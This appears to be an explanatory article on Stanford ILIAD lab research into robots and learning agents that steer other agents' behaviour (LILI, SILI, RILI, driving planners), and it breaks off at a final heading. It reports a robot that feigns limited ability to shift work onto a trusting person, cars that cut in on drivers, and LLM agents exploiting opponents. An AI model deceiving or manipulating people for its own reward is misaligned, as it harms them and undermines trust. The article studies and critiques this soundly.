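# Stanford ILIAD Lab's research on influencing other agents in multi-agent interaction

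## Why robots try to influence the agents around them

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) develops algorithms for robots and other AI systems that interact with people. Dorsa Sadigh, who works in computer science and electrical engineering, heads the lab. Its website lists among its goals robots that can "coordinate, collaborate, compete, or influence humans". Between 2016 and 2021, Sadigh and a changing group of co-authors pursued the goal of influence in a series of papers that led to two algorithms, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent, 2020) and SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent, 2021). Most of the recent entries in the lab's publications list instead concern teaching robots physical skills and building on large pretrained models.

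Influence has a narrow meaning in this literature. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) calls a robot influential only if its actions change a person's behaviour in a way that improves the robot's own performance. A delivery robot that makes pedestrians stare does not qualify if their staring doesn't help it perform better. The definition applies whether the person benefits or loses from the change.

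### Learning next to someone who adapts

LILI and SILI both use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, which scores the result. The program's policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training adjusts this rule to increase the total reward over time.

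This works best when the surroundings follow the same rules from one trial to the next. A robot arm learning to stack blocks can rely on gravity, but a robot learning next to another agent can't count on that agent to behave the same way each time, because the other agent may be learning too. The ego agent is the robot or program in training, and the only agent its designers control. The partner is the other agent, which can be human or machine, cooperative or competitive. The papers often use "opponent" for both cooperative and competitive partners.

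*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which introduced LILI, uses an autonomous car to illustrate the difficulty. The car is learning to slow down nearby human drivers so that it can do this safely ahead of traffic jams or roadworks. A driver who meets the car for the first time is cautious and brakes when it brakes. Because the driver could see no reason for the car to slow down, they overtake it without hesitating at the next meeting, and the policy that worked the first time fails.

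The car's situation and action were the same on both occasions, and only the driver had changed. Researchers call such a learning problem non-stationary because what the ego agent learned about its partner may no longer hold. One remedy is to discard old experience and train on recent data, but the ego agent then always adjusts after its partner has changed. This remedy also ignores that the driver changed in response to the car's own braking, so a car able to predict that response could have braked differently.

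### Driving as a leader-follower game

Sadigh first worked on such predictions as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Planners for autonomous cars had usually predicted where other vehicles would go and then kept out of their way, which produced defensive driving that other people found hard to interpret. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that other drivers react to the autonomous car. If a planner can predict those reactions, it can choose the car's actions to bring about the reaction it prefers.

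The interaction between an autonomous car and a human driver is naturally described as a two-player game, each player with its own reward function. The car's best plan depends on the driver's, which depends on the car's, and so on without end. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a detailed dissertation on the driving work, Sadigh (2017) gives two reasons for not solving the full game. The computation is prohibitive, and people on the road do not work out equilibria (pairs of plans in which neither side would gain by changing only its own plan).

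The planner uses a Stackelberg game instead, in which one player moves first, anticipating the other's best response. The car leads and the driver follows. Let x be the positions and speeds at the start, u the car's planned sequence of steering and acceleration, and h the driver's. Let D(x, u, h) be the driver's reward and C(x, u, h) the car's. For any plan u, the predicted response is

h(u) = the h that maximises D(x, u, h),

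and the car picks the u that maximises C(x, u, h(u)). Control engineers call such a system underactuated, since the car moves itself directly and the driver only indirectly.

Improving a plan step by step requires knowing how a small change in u would shift h(u), but there is no ready formula for h(u). Sadigh finds the shift by noting that the slope of D with respect to h is zero at the driver's best response, then differentiating that condition with respect to u. The car plans only a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Sadigh assumes that the driver can guess what the car is about to do over such a short stretch.

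All of this requires D in advance. Sadigh recorded people driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this function as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the distance to lane boundaries and to other cars. Sadigh estimated the weights from the recordings.

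Ten people, all with a licence and at least two years' experience, then drove against the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition the car's reward covered only ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition the researchers added a term for something they wanted the human driver to do, and they tested three such effects:

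- To slow the driver down, they penalised the car for the square of the driver's speed. The car merged in front of the driver, who braked. Squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
- To move the driver sideways, they rewarded the car for the driver's position to the left or to the right. The car sat across two lanes, and drivers went round it on the intended side (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
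- To make the driver go first at a crossing, they rewarded the car when that happened. The car backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went ahead (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

This small study found strong statistical evidence that the car's behaviour affected human drivers, who were tested one at a time in a simulator. The results are weaker evidence that the driver model is accurate. Human drivers slowed down, but their speeds did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. Sadigh also expects the model to fail in adversarial settings, where a driver would have reason to resist.

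The added reward term made the influence deliberate, but a robot can influence people without it. In simulation, Sadigh and colleagues also had the car optimise only for reaching its destination as fast as possible, and one resulting manoeuvre was merging in front of a human to save time. No one had programmed this manoeuvre or rewarded the car for slowing other people down. It emerged because the planner optimised for speed and could predict who would brake well enough to use that prediction.

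The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), relaxed the assumption that one set of weights fits every driver. The car estimates the driver's weights during the encounter and chooses its actions partly to improve that estimate. For instance, it might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there is attentive enough to make room. This probing identified driving styles significantly better than passive observation did.

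### From single drivers to roads, trust and teams

Other papers extended the idea beyond an encounter between two cars. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) used the same leader-follower planner in simulation to make human drivers open up gaps, so that autonomous cars could form tightly spaced platoons and more vehicles could fit on the road. In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2019) had a robot infer who in a group was following whom and then target the most influential leader. The robot drew that leader towards a goal in one task and, according to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, away from every goal in another.

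*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) is the paper that bears most directly on whether influence is good for the person. In one example, a robot that could easily carry two plates to the table brings only one. A person who takes this at face value concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the next two. Compared with the case where the person knows how easily the robot can carry plates, the robot's total reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, the person's falls from 4 to 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four. The robot chose the misleading action because it earned the most reward with a trusting person, not because Losey and Sadigh had asked for deception.

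These planners all rely on a model of the person written in advance. Sagheb and colleagues identify this as the main limit of the game-theoretic approach, because designers must know or estimate the person's reward function beforehand and assume that the person always reacts in the same way. A planner with fixed weights predicts that a driver will brake the same way at the hundredth merge as at the first, but drivers in later experiments learned to stop yielding. The lab came to a similar view. In *Learning and Influencing Interactions*, it explains that it turned to learned, compact descriptions of how a partner behaves because game-theoretic models of a partner do not scale to long series of repeated interactions.

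### The problem that LILI and SILI share

Drivers can coordinate without a detailed model of each other's every movement. Often they only need to know whether the car behind will follow or try to pass. Xie and colleagues represent this kind of knowledge as a latent strategy, z, which is a short list of numbers describing how the partner behaves during one interaction. The strategy is called latent because the ego agent never observes it directly. An interaction is one bounded encounter, such as a single meeting on the daily commute or one shot in air hockey, and the same two agents interact many times in a row.

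The mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a rule for how one state leads to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A hidden-parameter Markov decision process adds a quantity that the learner cannot see but that affects the transitions and rewards. Here this quantity is the partner's strategy, and the ego agent treats the partner's behaviour as part of the environment.

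| Symbol | Meaning | In the example of the autonomous car |
|---|---|---|
| s | state | where the car is and how fast it is going |
| a | the ego agent's action | steering, braking, accelerating |
| zⁱ | the partner's latent strategy in interaction i | the driver follows, or the driver passes |
| T | transition rule | what the road looks like a moment later |
| R | reward | credit for slowing the driver near roadworks |
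| H | number of time steps in an interaction | the length of one meeting |
| τⁱ | trajectory: the states, actions and rewards of interaction i | the car's record of that meeting |
| f | latent dynamics | how the driver's strategy changes by the next meeting |

The other agent's strategy, zⁱ, stays fixed during interaction i. It affects both the probability of the next state s′, given by the transition rule T(s′ | s, a, zⁱ), and the reward, R(s, zⁱ). In the driving example, a driver who is set on passing may lead other cars to pass as well, which changes how the traffic develops. That driver may also make it impossible for the ego car to hold anyone back, which changes the ego car's reward. The ego agent doesn't know T or R at the outset. It has only the record τⁱ, which does not include zⁱ.

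Between interactions the partner may move to a new strategy:

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f( · | zⁱ, τⁱ)

Under this rule, called the latent dynamics, the next strategy is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the old strategy and on what happened in the last interaction. Since τⁱ includes the ego agent's own actions, the ego agent influences which strategy it will face next. Earlier work also described a changing environment as a sequence of hidden-parameter processes, but in that work the parameters changed independently of the learner's actions. Under that assumption, a learner can forecast changes but can't influence them.

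Influence is worthwhile because the ego agent's objective is the sum of its rewards over all interactions, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose braking hard gives the car a reward of 10 in the first interaction but makes the driver always pass afterwards, leaving the car with no further reward. Braking gently keeps the driver behind and gives a reward of 6 in every interaction. An agent that maximises each interaction separately brakes hard. With γ = 0.9, however, braking gently gives a total of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60, compared with 10 for braking hard.

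Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) use the same formulation, with small changes of notation, in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, the paper that introduced SILI. They add that if the partner's strategy stopped changing, the ego agent would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to learn.

The formulation makes some strong assumptions. It does not fit a partner who changes tactics halfway through an encounter, or one who holds a grudge from five encounters ago, unless z somehow encodes the grudge. The partner must also be predictable enough to describe with a few numbers. Xie and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail, for instance when the partner is itself a reinforcement learner, but consider it reasonable for people. The formulation also assumes that the rule f, which determines how the partner's strategy changes, stays fixed. Sagheb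 and colleagues regard this as the weak point over long periods.

In return, designers no longer need to know or estimate what the partner wants. The 2016 planner included the driver's reward, D, but here the ego agent's objective contains only its own reward. This may do no harm when a car slows people down before roadworks, since the driver presumably wants to arrive safely too. But if a robot is rewarded for carrying fewer plates, shifting that work to a person would count as a success under the same objective.

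## LILI: learning a partner's strategy and steering it

LILI trains an ego agent to predict which strategy its partner will use next and to act on that prediction. Xie and colleagues trained the agent using only its own states, actions and rewards, with no record of the partner's actions.

### Predicting the next strategy

LILI trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the record of the last interaction, τⁱ⁻¹, and predicts the partner's latent strategy in the next one, zⁱ. The decoder takes that prediction and the ego agent's state and action at one timestep of the next interaction, and estimates the resulting state and reward.

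Since the ego agent never observes the real strategy, training cannot compare zⁱ with a correct answer. It compares the decoder's estimates with what the ego agent went on to experience. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sⁱₜ₊₁, rⁱₜ | sⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, τⁱ⁻¹)

Here p is the probability that the encoder and decoder together assign to the next state and reward that actually occurred. The sums run over every time step t of every interaction i after the first. Since the decoder already has the ego agent's state and action, it mainly lacks information about the partner, which the encoder can put into zⁱ to improve the score.

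One of the test tasks shows how this is possible. The ego agent has to reach a target it can't see, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from the target. A few of these distances, measured from different places, narrow down where the target was. The target then moves in a direction that depends on where the ego agent stopped, which is also in the record. The record of one interaction is therefore enough to work out the target's next position.

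The encoder thus learns the latent dynamics without anyone having to specify them. But its input is only the latest interaction, so the prediction can be accurate only if that interaction reveals both the partner's old strategy and whatever the partner is reacting to.

The policy, π(a | s, zⁱ), picks an action from the current state and the predicted strategy. Xie and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. SAC trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action, and an actor, which learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. It also gives the actor some credit for keeping its choices random, so that it goes on exploring. Training repeats three steps:

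1. The encoder predicts zⁱ from the previous interaction.
2. The ego agent plays interaction i with this prediction as an input to its policy, and stores the record.
3. The algorithm draws pairs of consecutive interactions from storage. It adjusts the encoder and decoder so that they reconstruct the later interaction better from the earlier one, and it adjusts the actor and critic to earn more reward.

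The decoder serves only for training. When the ego agent acts, it needs just the encoder and the policy.

### Why influence emerges

An agent with a perfect prediction could still do no more than react to it. A goalkeeper who knows that the next shot will go right can move right, without ever trying to affect the shot after that. What makes LILI go further is the quantity that its policy maximises:

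Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ) ]

This is the discounted total described earlier. The inner sum covers the steps of one interaction, and the outer sum covers all the interactions.

This expression contains no term for influence, but the ego agent's actions in interaction i affect the partner's next strategy, zⁱ⁺¹, and so the reward in interaction i + 1. The critic therefore has to account for reward in later interactions, and the ego agent learns to influence its partner when doing so increases its reward across interactions. For example, if stopping in one place tends to bring about a partner strategy that gives the ego agent more reward in the next interaction, the critic learns to rate that stopping place more highly, and the actor learns to choose it.

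Xie and colleagues tested this by removing the outer sum. The resulting agent, LILI (no influence), has the same encoder and decoder but maximises the reward of each interaction separately. It still predicts the partner's behaviour but is not rewarded for steering the partner.

Other methods aim at influence explicitly. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives an agent extra reward for changing what others do. It measures this influence by comparing another agent's likely response to the action taken with its average response across the actions the first agent could have taken instead. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) has the ego agent calculate how its partner's next learning step will change the partner's policy, then adjust its own policy to push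 that step in a direction that increases the ego agent's reward.

Jaques and colleagues give an agent extra reward for any change it causes in the other agent's behaviour, and they acknowledge that it might earn this reward in uncooperative ways. LILI benefits only from changes that raise its own task reward, whether or not they suit the partner. Foerster and colleagues' method requires an assumption about how the partner learns, but LILI does not. Researchers call this deliberate steering of a partner's learning "opponent shaping". *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended it to agents built on large language models. These agents led opponents into exploitable positions in competitive games and improved coordination in cooperative ones.

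### Trapping a hidden target

LILI's influence is clearest in the task with the unseen target. The ego agent is a point moving on a plane, and the target sits on a circle. Between interactions, the target moves 0.2 radians around the circle, about a thirtieth of a full lap. Its direction depends on whether the ego agent stopped inside or outside the circle. The ego agent always starts near the top of the circle, so it can reach some target positions sooner than others and lose less reward on the way.

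Four learning agents handled this in different ways:

- SAC on its own, with no model of the partner, went to the centre of the circle every time. That is a sensible choice for an agent that has no idea where the target is. It also means always stopping inside the circle, which by the task's rule keeps the target travelling round in the same direction.
- LILAC, an earlier algorithm that treats the partner's changes as independent of the ego agent's actions, made inaccurate predictions.
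- LILI (no influence) predicted the target's position correctly and followed it wherever it went, including to the far side.
- LILI kept the target near the top of the circle, close to its own starting point. The rule allows this because an agent that alternates between stopping inside and outside sends the target one step forward and one step back.

LILI's final reward was −0.72, where zero would be perfect. SAC, which had no information about the target, scored about −5.0. The oracle, a comparison agent that is given the partner's hidden strategy and therefore the target's location, scored −0.54. LILI thus closed about 96% of the gap between SAC and the oracle.

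These results depend on a partner that follows a simple rule. LILI performed worse when Xie and colleagues added noise and when the partner's choices depended on a longer history. The second weakness follows from the design, since the encoder takes only one interaction as input, which leaves out what happened several interactions ago.

In two other simulations, a landing task and a driving task, the ego agent had nothing to gain from influencing its partner because every partner strategy was equally useful to it. LILI with and without influence are therefore equivalent in these tasks. The landing site alternated between two places, and SAC landed in the middle while LILI (no influence) landed on the correct side. In the driving task, SAC always moved into the left lane, even when the other car did the same, while LILI (no influence) anticipated the other car's lane and took the opposite one.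 These results support the claim that LILI can predict a partner, but the evidence that it can steer one comes from the hidden target and air hockey tasks.

The hidden target also rewards influence almost immediately, because each step in the right direction makes the next interaction easier. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested LILI in games where an agent must give up reward for longer before influence benefits it. In one, Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones. The partner was a simple learning program that initially favoured its own preferred concert. Their agent, FURTHER, which maximises long-run average reward, kept choosing its own favourite and earned nothing until the partner gave way, after which it earned 2 per round. LILI often settled for the partner's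 favourite instead.

The discount factor explains why. Suppose giving in yields a reward of 1 per round, as in the usual version of the game. Holding out for n rounds and then receiving 2 per round is worth more only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, the partner must give way within six rounds for that to hold, and with γ = 0.99, within 68. Raising γ did not solve the problem in practice, because learning became unstable as γ approached 1, and LILI fell short of the best outcome at every value Kim and colleagues tried. In a simulated wrestling match between two four-legged robots, FURTHER beat LILI 60.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues were comparing LILI with their own method, but the limitation they identified comes from LILI's objective.

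### Air hockey between two robots

Xie and colleagues then tested LILI on physical robots. One robot, the striker, shot a puck to the left, middle or right, and the ego agent had to block it. The ego agent could see how far the puck had travelled towards it but not where the striker was aiming, so it had to predict the direction from the previous shot. It received a reward for blocking and a bonus for blocking on the left, which gave it a reason to get the striker to shoot left.

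Random play blocked 18% of shots. SAC, which treats the striker as if its strategy never changed, blocked 44%, and LILI blocked 91%. Most of this gain can come from prediction alone, because a goalkeeper that knows where the next shot is going can block it without influencing the striker.

The striker's shots provide evidence of LILI's influence. Xie and colleagues found that over the final 200 interactions, 41% of shots against LILI went left, the bonus side, while shots against LILI (no influence) were spread evenly over the three directions. LILI therefore drew about 82 shots to the left, compared with about 67 under an even spread. LILI's average reward per shot was 1.15, compared with 1.0 for the version without influence.

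LILI was trying to attract shots to the left, and 41% went there, but the striker's programming limited left shots to 50%. The striker chose each direction from a fixed table, based on where its last shot had gone and on which side of the puck the ego agent's paddle had stopped. No entry allowed two left shots in a row, so at most 100 of the final 200 shots could go left. LILI achieved a little under half of the possible increase over an even spread.

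The table also shows how a goalkeeper can reach that ceiling. If the last shot went down the middle and the paddle stopped on a particular side of the puck, the next shot goes left. If the paddle stops on that same side again, the shot after that goes back to the middle. A goalkeeper that always stops slightly to this side therefore faces shots that alternate between left and middle, and it collects the bonus on every second shot if it blocks them all. A shot to the right interrupts the pattern only briefly, because the striker never aims right twice in a row either.

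LILI learned an imperfect version of this solution. According to the Stanford AI Lab, it induced the striker to alternate between left and middle. Xie and colleagues also noticed that LILI blocked shots with the edges of its paddle. These edge blocks may have been how LILI influenced the striker. Under the rules in the table, the paddle's position determines the next shot, and a paddle whose centre stops beside the puck can still block with its edge. No experiment has tested this inference.

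The robot striker was easy to influence because it switched between three strategies by a fixed rule and did not learn from being blocked. A human striker could notice that half the shots were going to the goalkeeper's favourite side and stop shooting there.

### The test with a person

The study's only human opponent was an expert player who followed the same rule as the robot striker when choosing where to aim. The main difference was that the player's aim was imperfect, so the shots were less regular than those the ego agent had trained on.

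| Ego agent | Shots blocked against the person |
|---|---|
| SAC | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| LILI (no influence) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| LILI | not tested in the reported trial |

Xie and colleagues had planned to use full LILI, but they found that the policy worked against the robot and not against a human opponent, so they used the version without influence. The trial suggests that LILI can still make useful predictions despite some human imprecision, at least with one person who follows a known rule. It didn't test whether LILI can influence a human or learn a strategy that a person has chosen.

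Stanford's accounts of the work differ in how fully they report this. The Stanford AI Lab's post, which draws directly on the paper, explains that full LILI was too brittle for human opponents and that the person played against the version without influence. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a more favourable account, *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020), a week after the paper appeared. It describes the results with a human striker as "similar but not quite as impressive", which Sadigh attributes to the complexities and imperfections of human movement, but does not mention that the human faced a different version of the algorithm. It also says the robot striker "continually" aimed where the goalkeeper was most likely to block, although only 41% of its shots went to the side with the bonus.

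Stanford ILIAD also overstates LILI's results on its research page, where it writes that LILI can play air hockey with a "robot or human" partner without prior knowledge of the partner's strategy. With a human partner, this is true only of the version without influence, and the person was following the same rule that the ego agent had already encountered in training.

The paper won the Best Paper award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL, 2020). According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the partners in the experiments had only a few simple strategies, and the next steps were to try more complex strategies and to train alongside real people. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) later tested full LILI with 22 people in one experiment and 11 in another, and concluded that it fails to influence actual humans.

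## SILI: steering a partner towards a stable strategy

LILI has to learn how its partner's strategy changes and how to respond to each strategy that might come next. Wang and colleagues, who presented SILI at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, argue that this can be impractical. Estimating the partner's current strategy is already hard with limited data, and learning how each strategy leads to the next takes even more. If the ego agent can get its partner to stop changing strategy, it only has to learn how to respond to one.

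The paper's example is two teammates playing beach volleyball. When the ball falls between them, either could go for it, and one player may need many games to learn to predict what the other will do. It is simpler for that player to step back clearly each time, so that the teammate learns to take these balls.

### The stability reward

SILI keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but adds a measure of how much the partner has changed. Wang and colleagues call two consecutive strategies pairwise ε-stable if

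d(zⁱ⁺¹, zⁱ) < ε

where d is the distance between the strategies and ε is a small threshold. An earlier method, SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), instead rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already seen. By that standard, a partner who switches unpredictably between two familiar strategies can look stable. The pairwise definition counts every switch as a change.

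SILI measures the distance between the encoder's predictions for consecutive interactions. The stability reward is the negative of this distance, and SILI combines it with the ordinary task reward:

R_stable = −d(zⁱ, zⁱ⁻¹)

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

The agent pursues only the task when β = 0, and tries only to keep its partner's strategy from changing when β = 1. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5, which weights the two goals equally. Their policy takes the two latest predicted strategies as input because the stability reward depends on both.

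Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of strategy code. A continuous code is a point in space, and d is the straight-line distance between two points. Because the encoder's predictions are noisy, it may place an unchanged partner at slightly different points after two interactions, and the ego agent then loses reward for a change that never happened. A discrete code assigns each strategy to one of a limited number of categories. The penalty is 1 if the category changes and 0 otherwise, so small errors often have no effect. Discrete codes can't show how far a strategy has moved, but judging whether two strategies belong together is easier than measuring the distance between them. They found that discrete codes gave a more consistent reward signal, and they reported results with continuous codes for only one task.

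An invented example shows how the combined reward changes the agent's choice. Suppose the task reward is minus the distance from a hidden target, the codes are discrete and β = 0.5. Leaving discounting aside, the agent can choose between two stopping places:

- Stopping 0.1 from the target, in a place that makes the target jump, scores 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.55.
- Stopping 0.3 from the target, in a place that makes it stay, scores 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.15.

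The first place earns more task reward, but the second earns more combined reward. SILI receives the penalty for the jump in the next interaction, when the target has moved. It can still learn to avoid causing the jump because, like LILI, it maximises reward across interactions.

### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks. In each task, the partner followed a fixed rule that gave the ego agent a way to keep the partner's strategy from changing.

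| Task | What the ego agent has to do | What keeps the partner's strategy the same |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 3 positions | reach a hidden target on a circle | stopping outside the circle |
| Circle, 8 positions | the same, with more possible positions | stopping outside the circle |
| Circle, continuous | the same, with infinitely many positions | stopping outside the circle |
| Circle, unequal | the same, with two unstable positions near the start | settling for a stable position farther away |
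| Driving | pass a slower car without a collision | moving into the left lane early |
| Sawyer-Reach | move a robot arm to the partner's hidden goal | finishing with the arm above a set height |
| Speaker-listener | reach a goal that the partner describes in an unknown code | passing close to the speaker |

SILI earned about as much task reward as the oracle in the first six tasks and more in the seventh. In the three-position circle and robot-arm tasks, the oracle already knew where to go, so it did not need to stabilise its partner. SILI did equally well without that knowledge by keeping the target in one place.

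In the driving task, the road has three lanes and a hazard ahead in the centre, so both cars must change lanes. If the ego car moves left early enough for the other driver to react, the other car moves right at their next meeting. Otherwise, the other car next moves into the lane the ego car last used to pass, which risks a collision. SILI learned to pass early on the left, so the other car kept right. Wang and colleagues report that it was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions.

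In the speaker-listener task, the partner is the speaker, which knows which of three places is the goal and sends a message about it. The speaker's strategy is the code that links messages to places. If the ego agent passes near the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code for the next interaction. Otherwise, it may switch to a new one at random. The ego agent can observe whether the code has changed, so SILI needs no encoder in this task.

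The oracle is told which code the speaker is using, but it still has to learn what each message means under that code. With one message for each place, for example, the oracle would have six possible codes to learn. SILI can beat the oracle because it keeps the speaker on a single code and so has to learn only that one.

This task also shows why a separate stability reward can help. Passing near the speaker requires a detour, which lowers the task reward at first. LILI began to stabilise the speaker around interaction 1,250, but its task reward fell and it abandoned the behaviour. SILI started around interaction 250 and continued, because the stability reward made up for the lost task reward while SILI was still learning the code.

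Wang and colleagues also varied β from 0 to 1 in the three-position circle. The agent learned to keep the target still when β was at least 0.4, and it earned the most task reward with β between 0.4 and 0.8. At higher values, it focused on keeping the target still and neglected getting close to it. Wang and colleagues suggest changing β during training, so that the agent first learns to stabilise its partner and then learns the best response. They report this test for only one task, so the best range could differ in others.

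### When stabilising is possible, and who benefits

The ego agent can stabilise its partner only if some action of its own leads the partner to keep the same strategy. In LILI's hidden-target task, the target always moved, so no agent could have kept it still. SILI's circle tasks use a different rule, under which stopping outside the circle keeps the target still. The experiments therefore show that SILI can discover a stabilising action when the designers have provided one, but not how often real partners can be stabilised this way.

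Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run:

V*(s₁, z_stable) ≥ V*(s₁, z) for every other strategy z

V* is the most reward the ego agent could expect from the starting state s₁ against a given partner strategy. The condition requires the stable strategy to be at least as good for the ego agent as any other partner strategy. Most of the tasks meet it because all the partner's strategies are equally good for the ego agent.

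The unequal circle does not meet this condition, since the unstable targets are closer to the start and easier to reach. SILI still beat the other learning methods there, because they went for the nearby targets without learning to stabilise the partner's strategy. But stability would have been a poor aim in LILI's air hockey game, because the striker never shot towards the bonus side twice in a row.

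SILI's objective, like LILI's, leaves out the partner's reward, so a stable strategy may not be good for the partner. Suppose an autonomous car cuts in front of the same commuter every morning until the commuter always brakes for it. The commuter's strategy is then stable and the car earns the full stability reward, but the commuter loses time every day. This problem does not arise in the volleyball example because both players share the goal of winning the match.

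### Agents that give each other rewards

Sadigh's lab also explored a way to reach stable outcomes that are good for both agents. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let agents give each other part of their reward during training. Each agent still maximises only its own reward, but the researchers judge the outcome by the sum of both agents' rewards.

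The main example is Stag Hunt, in which two players choose separately whether to hunt or forage. Foraging always earns 1. Hunting earns 2 each if both hunt, but in the medium-risk version a player who hunts alone gets −6. The outcomes where both hunt and where both forage are stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. However, hunting has a higher expected reward only if the other player is more than 87.5% likely to hunt, so learning agents often settle for foraging.

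Gifting lets each player give the other 10 from its own reward alongside either move. A player who hunts alone and receives a gift gets 4 instead of −6, which makes hunting less risky while both agents are learning. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues proved that players stop giving gifts once play settles in a one-round game, because a player always earns more by keeping the reward. Gifting therefore doesn't add new stable outcomes, but it can make the better one more likely.

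Over 1,024 training runs, the share that ended with both players hunting rose from 8.6% without gifts to 21.4% with them. When hunting alone earned −10, gifts raised the share from 0% to 19.0%. When it earned −2, the share fell from 25.4% to 22.0% with gifts. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging. The method also requires that agents can transfer reward to each other, whereas SILI only needs to act on a partner that its designers do not control.

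### Partners who follow different rules

SILI's experiments used only scripted partners, and in each task the partner changed according to a single rule. People may react differently to the same robot, and the way one person reacts may change over time. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) developed Robustly Influencing Latent Intent (*RILI*) to deal with such partners. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) later observed in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that this line of work still commonly assumed a fixed rule.

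RILI trains the robot with several partners who follow different rules, and the robot isn't told when the partner changes. One interaction may not be enough to identify the partner's rule, so in the simulations RILI's encoder took the last four interactions as input. For an unfamiliar partner, a version called RILI-Transfer keeps the policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then estimates how well behaviours from earlier training would work with the new partner and uses the most promising one.

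In simulations with changing partners, RILI outperformed both LILI and SILI. Parekh and Losey later tested all three with a hidden target that moved around a circle in steps whose size changed about 300 times over 30,000 interactions. RILI came close to the oracle, while LILI and SILI did about as well as SAC, which has no model of the partner. The target's steps did not depend on the ego agent's actions, so the agent could not influence or stabilise the target. This result is therefore evidence that RILI is better than LILI and SILI at recognising and predicting changing partners.

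Parekh and colleagues then compared RILI-Transfer with SILI in a study with 18 people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the participant stacked them into a tower. The robot earned more reward when more blocks were in its target order, which the participants did not know. Each participant built 35 towers, with the robot using either SILI or RILI-Transfer.

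The researchers worried that everyone would naturally put the closest block at the bottom, so they assigned a different building order to each of three groups of six. One group built from the top down, one from the middle out, and one from the ends in. Before the study, the robot had trained with simulated partners who built from the bottom up, the top down or the middle out, but never from the ends in.

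RILI-Transfer earned higher rewards than SILI with all three groups, and the difference was statistically significant over the last five towers (F(1, 88) = 72.06, p < 0.001). RILI-Transfer spread the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the closest one first and build the tower the algorithm was aiming for. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people then built random towers instead of settling into the stable strategy SILI was designed to produce.

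The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the participants were split evenly, each combination of rule and algorithm had only three people. The 88 degrees of freedom also fit a test that treated all 90 scores as independent, which would overstate the certainty because each participant contributed five. Most importantly, the participants followed assigned rules, although they sometimes departed from them when the blocks were close together. The study shows that a robot can learn to use such rules to influence people, but not that it can influence people who choose for themselves how to respond.

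Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom in their 22-person experiment, a game of tag in which participants hid on a circle from a virtual robot. They chose their own tactics but could move at most a quarter of the way round between rounds. The experiment compared RILI with LILI, partly because LILI had done better than SILI in pilot tests with simulated humans. Over 15,000 rounds with each algorithm, RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did. In the last 1,000 rounds, people playing against RILI also hid significantly more often in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point, which is more direct evidence of influence. Learning from scratch took far more rounds than one person would normally play, and RILI carried what it had learned from each participant to the next.

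In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained their agent on recordings of people playing a cooking game together instead of using scripted partners. By combining pieces of different recordings, the agent learned to leave a plate near its partner to get them to serve the soup, a tactic that appeared in none of the recordings. In tests with 10 people, it outperformed agents that imitated the recorded players.

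## Influence over people: how long it lasts, what it costs and when it is manipulation

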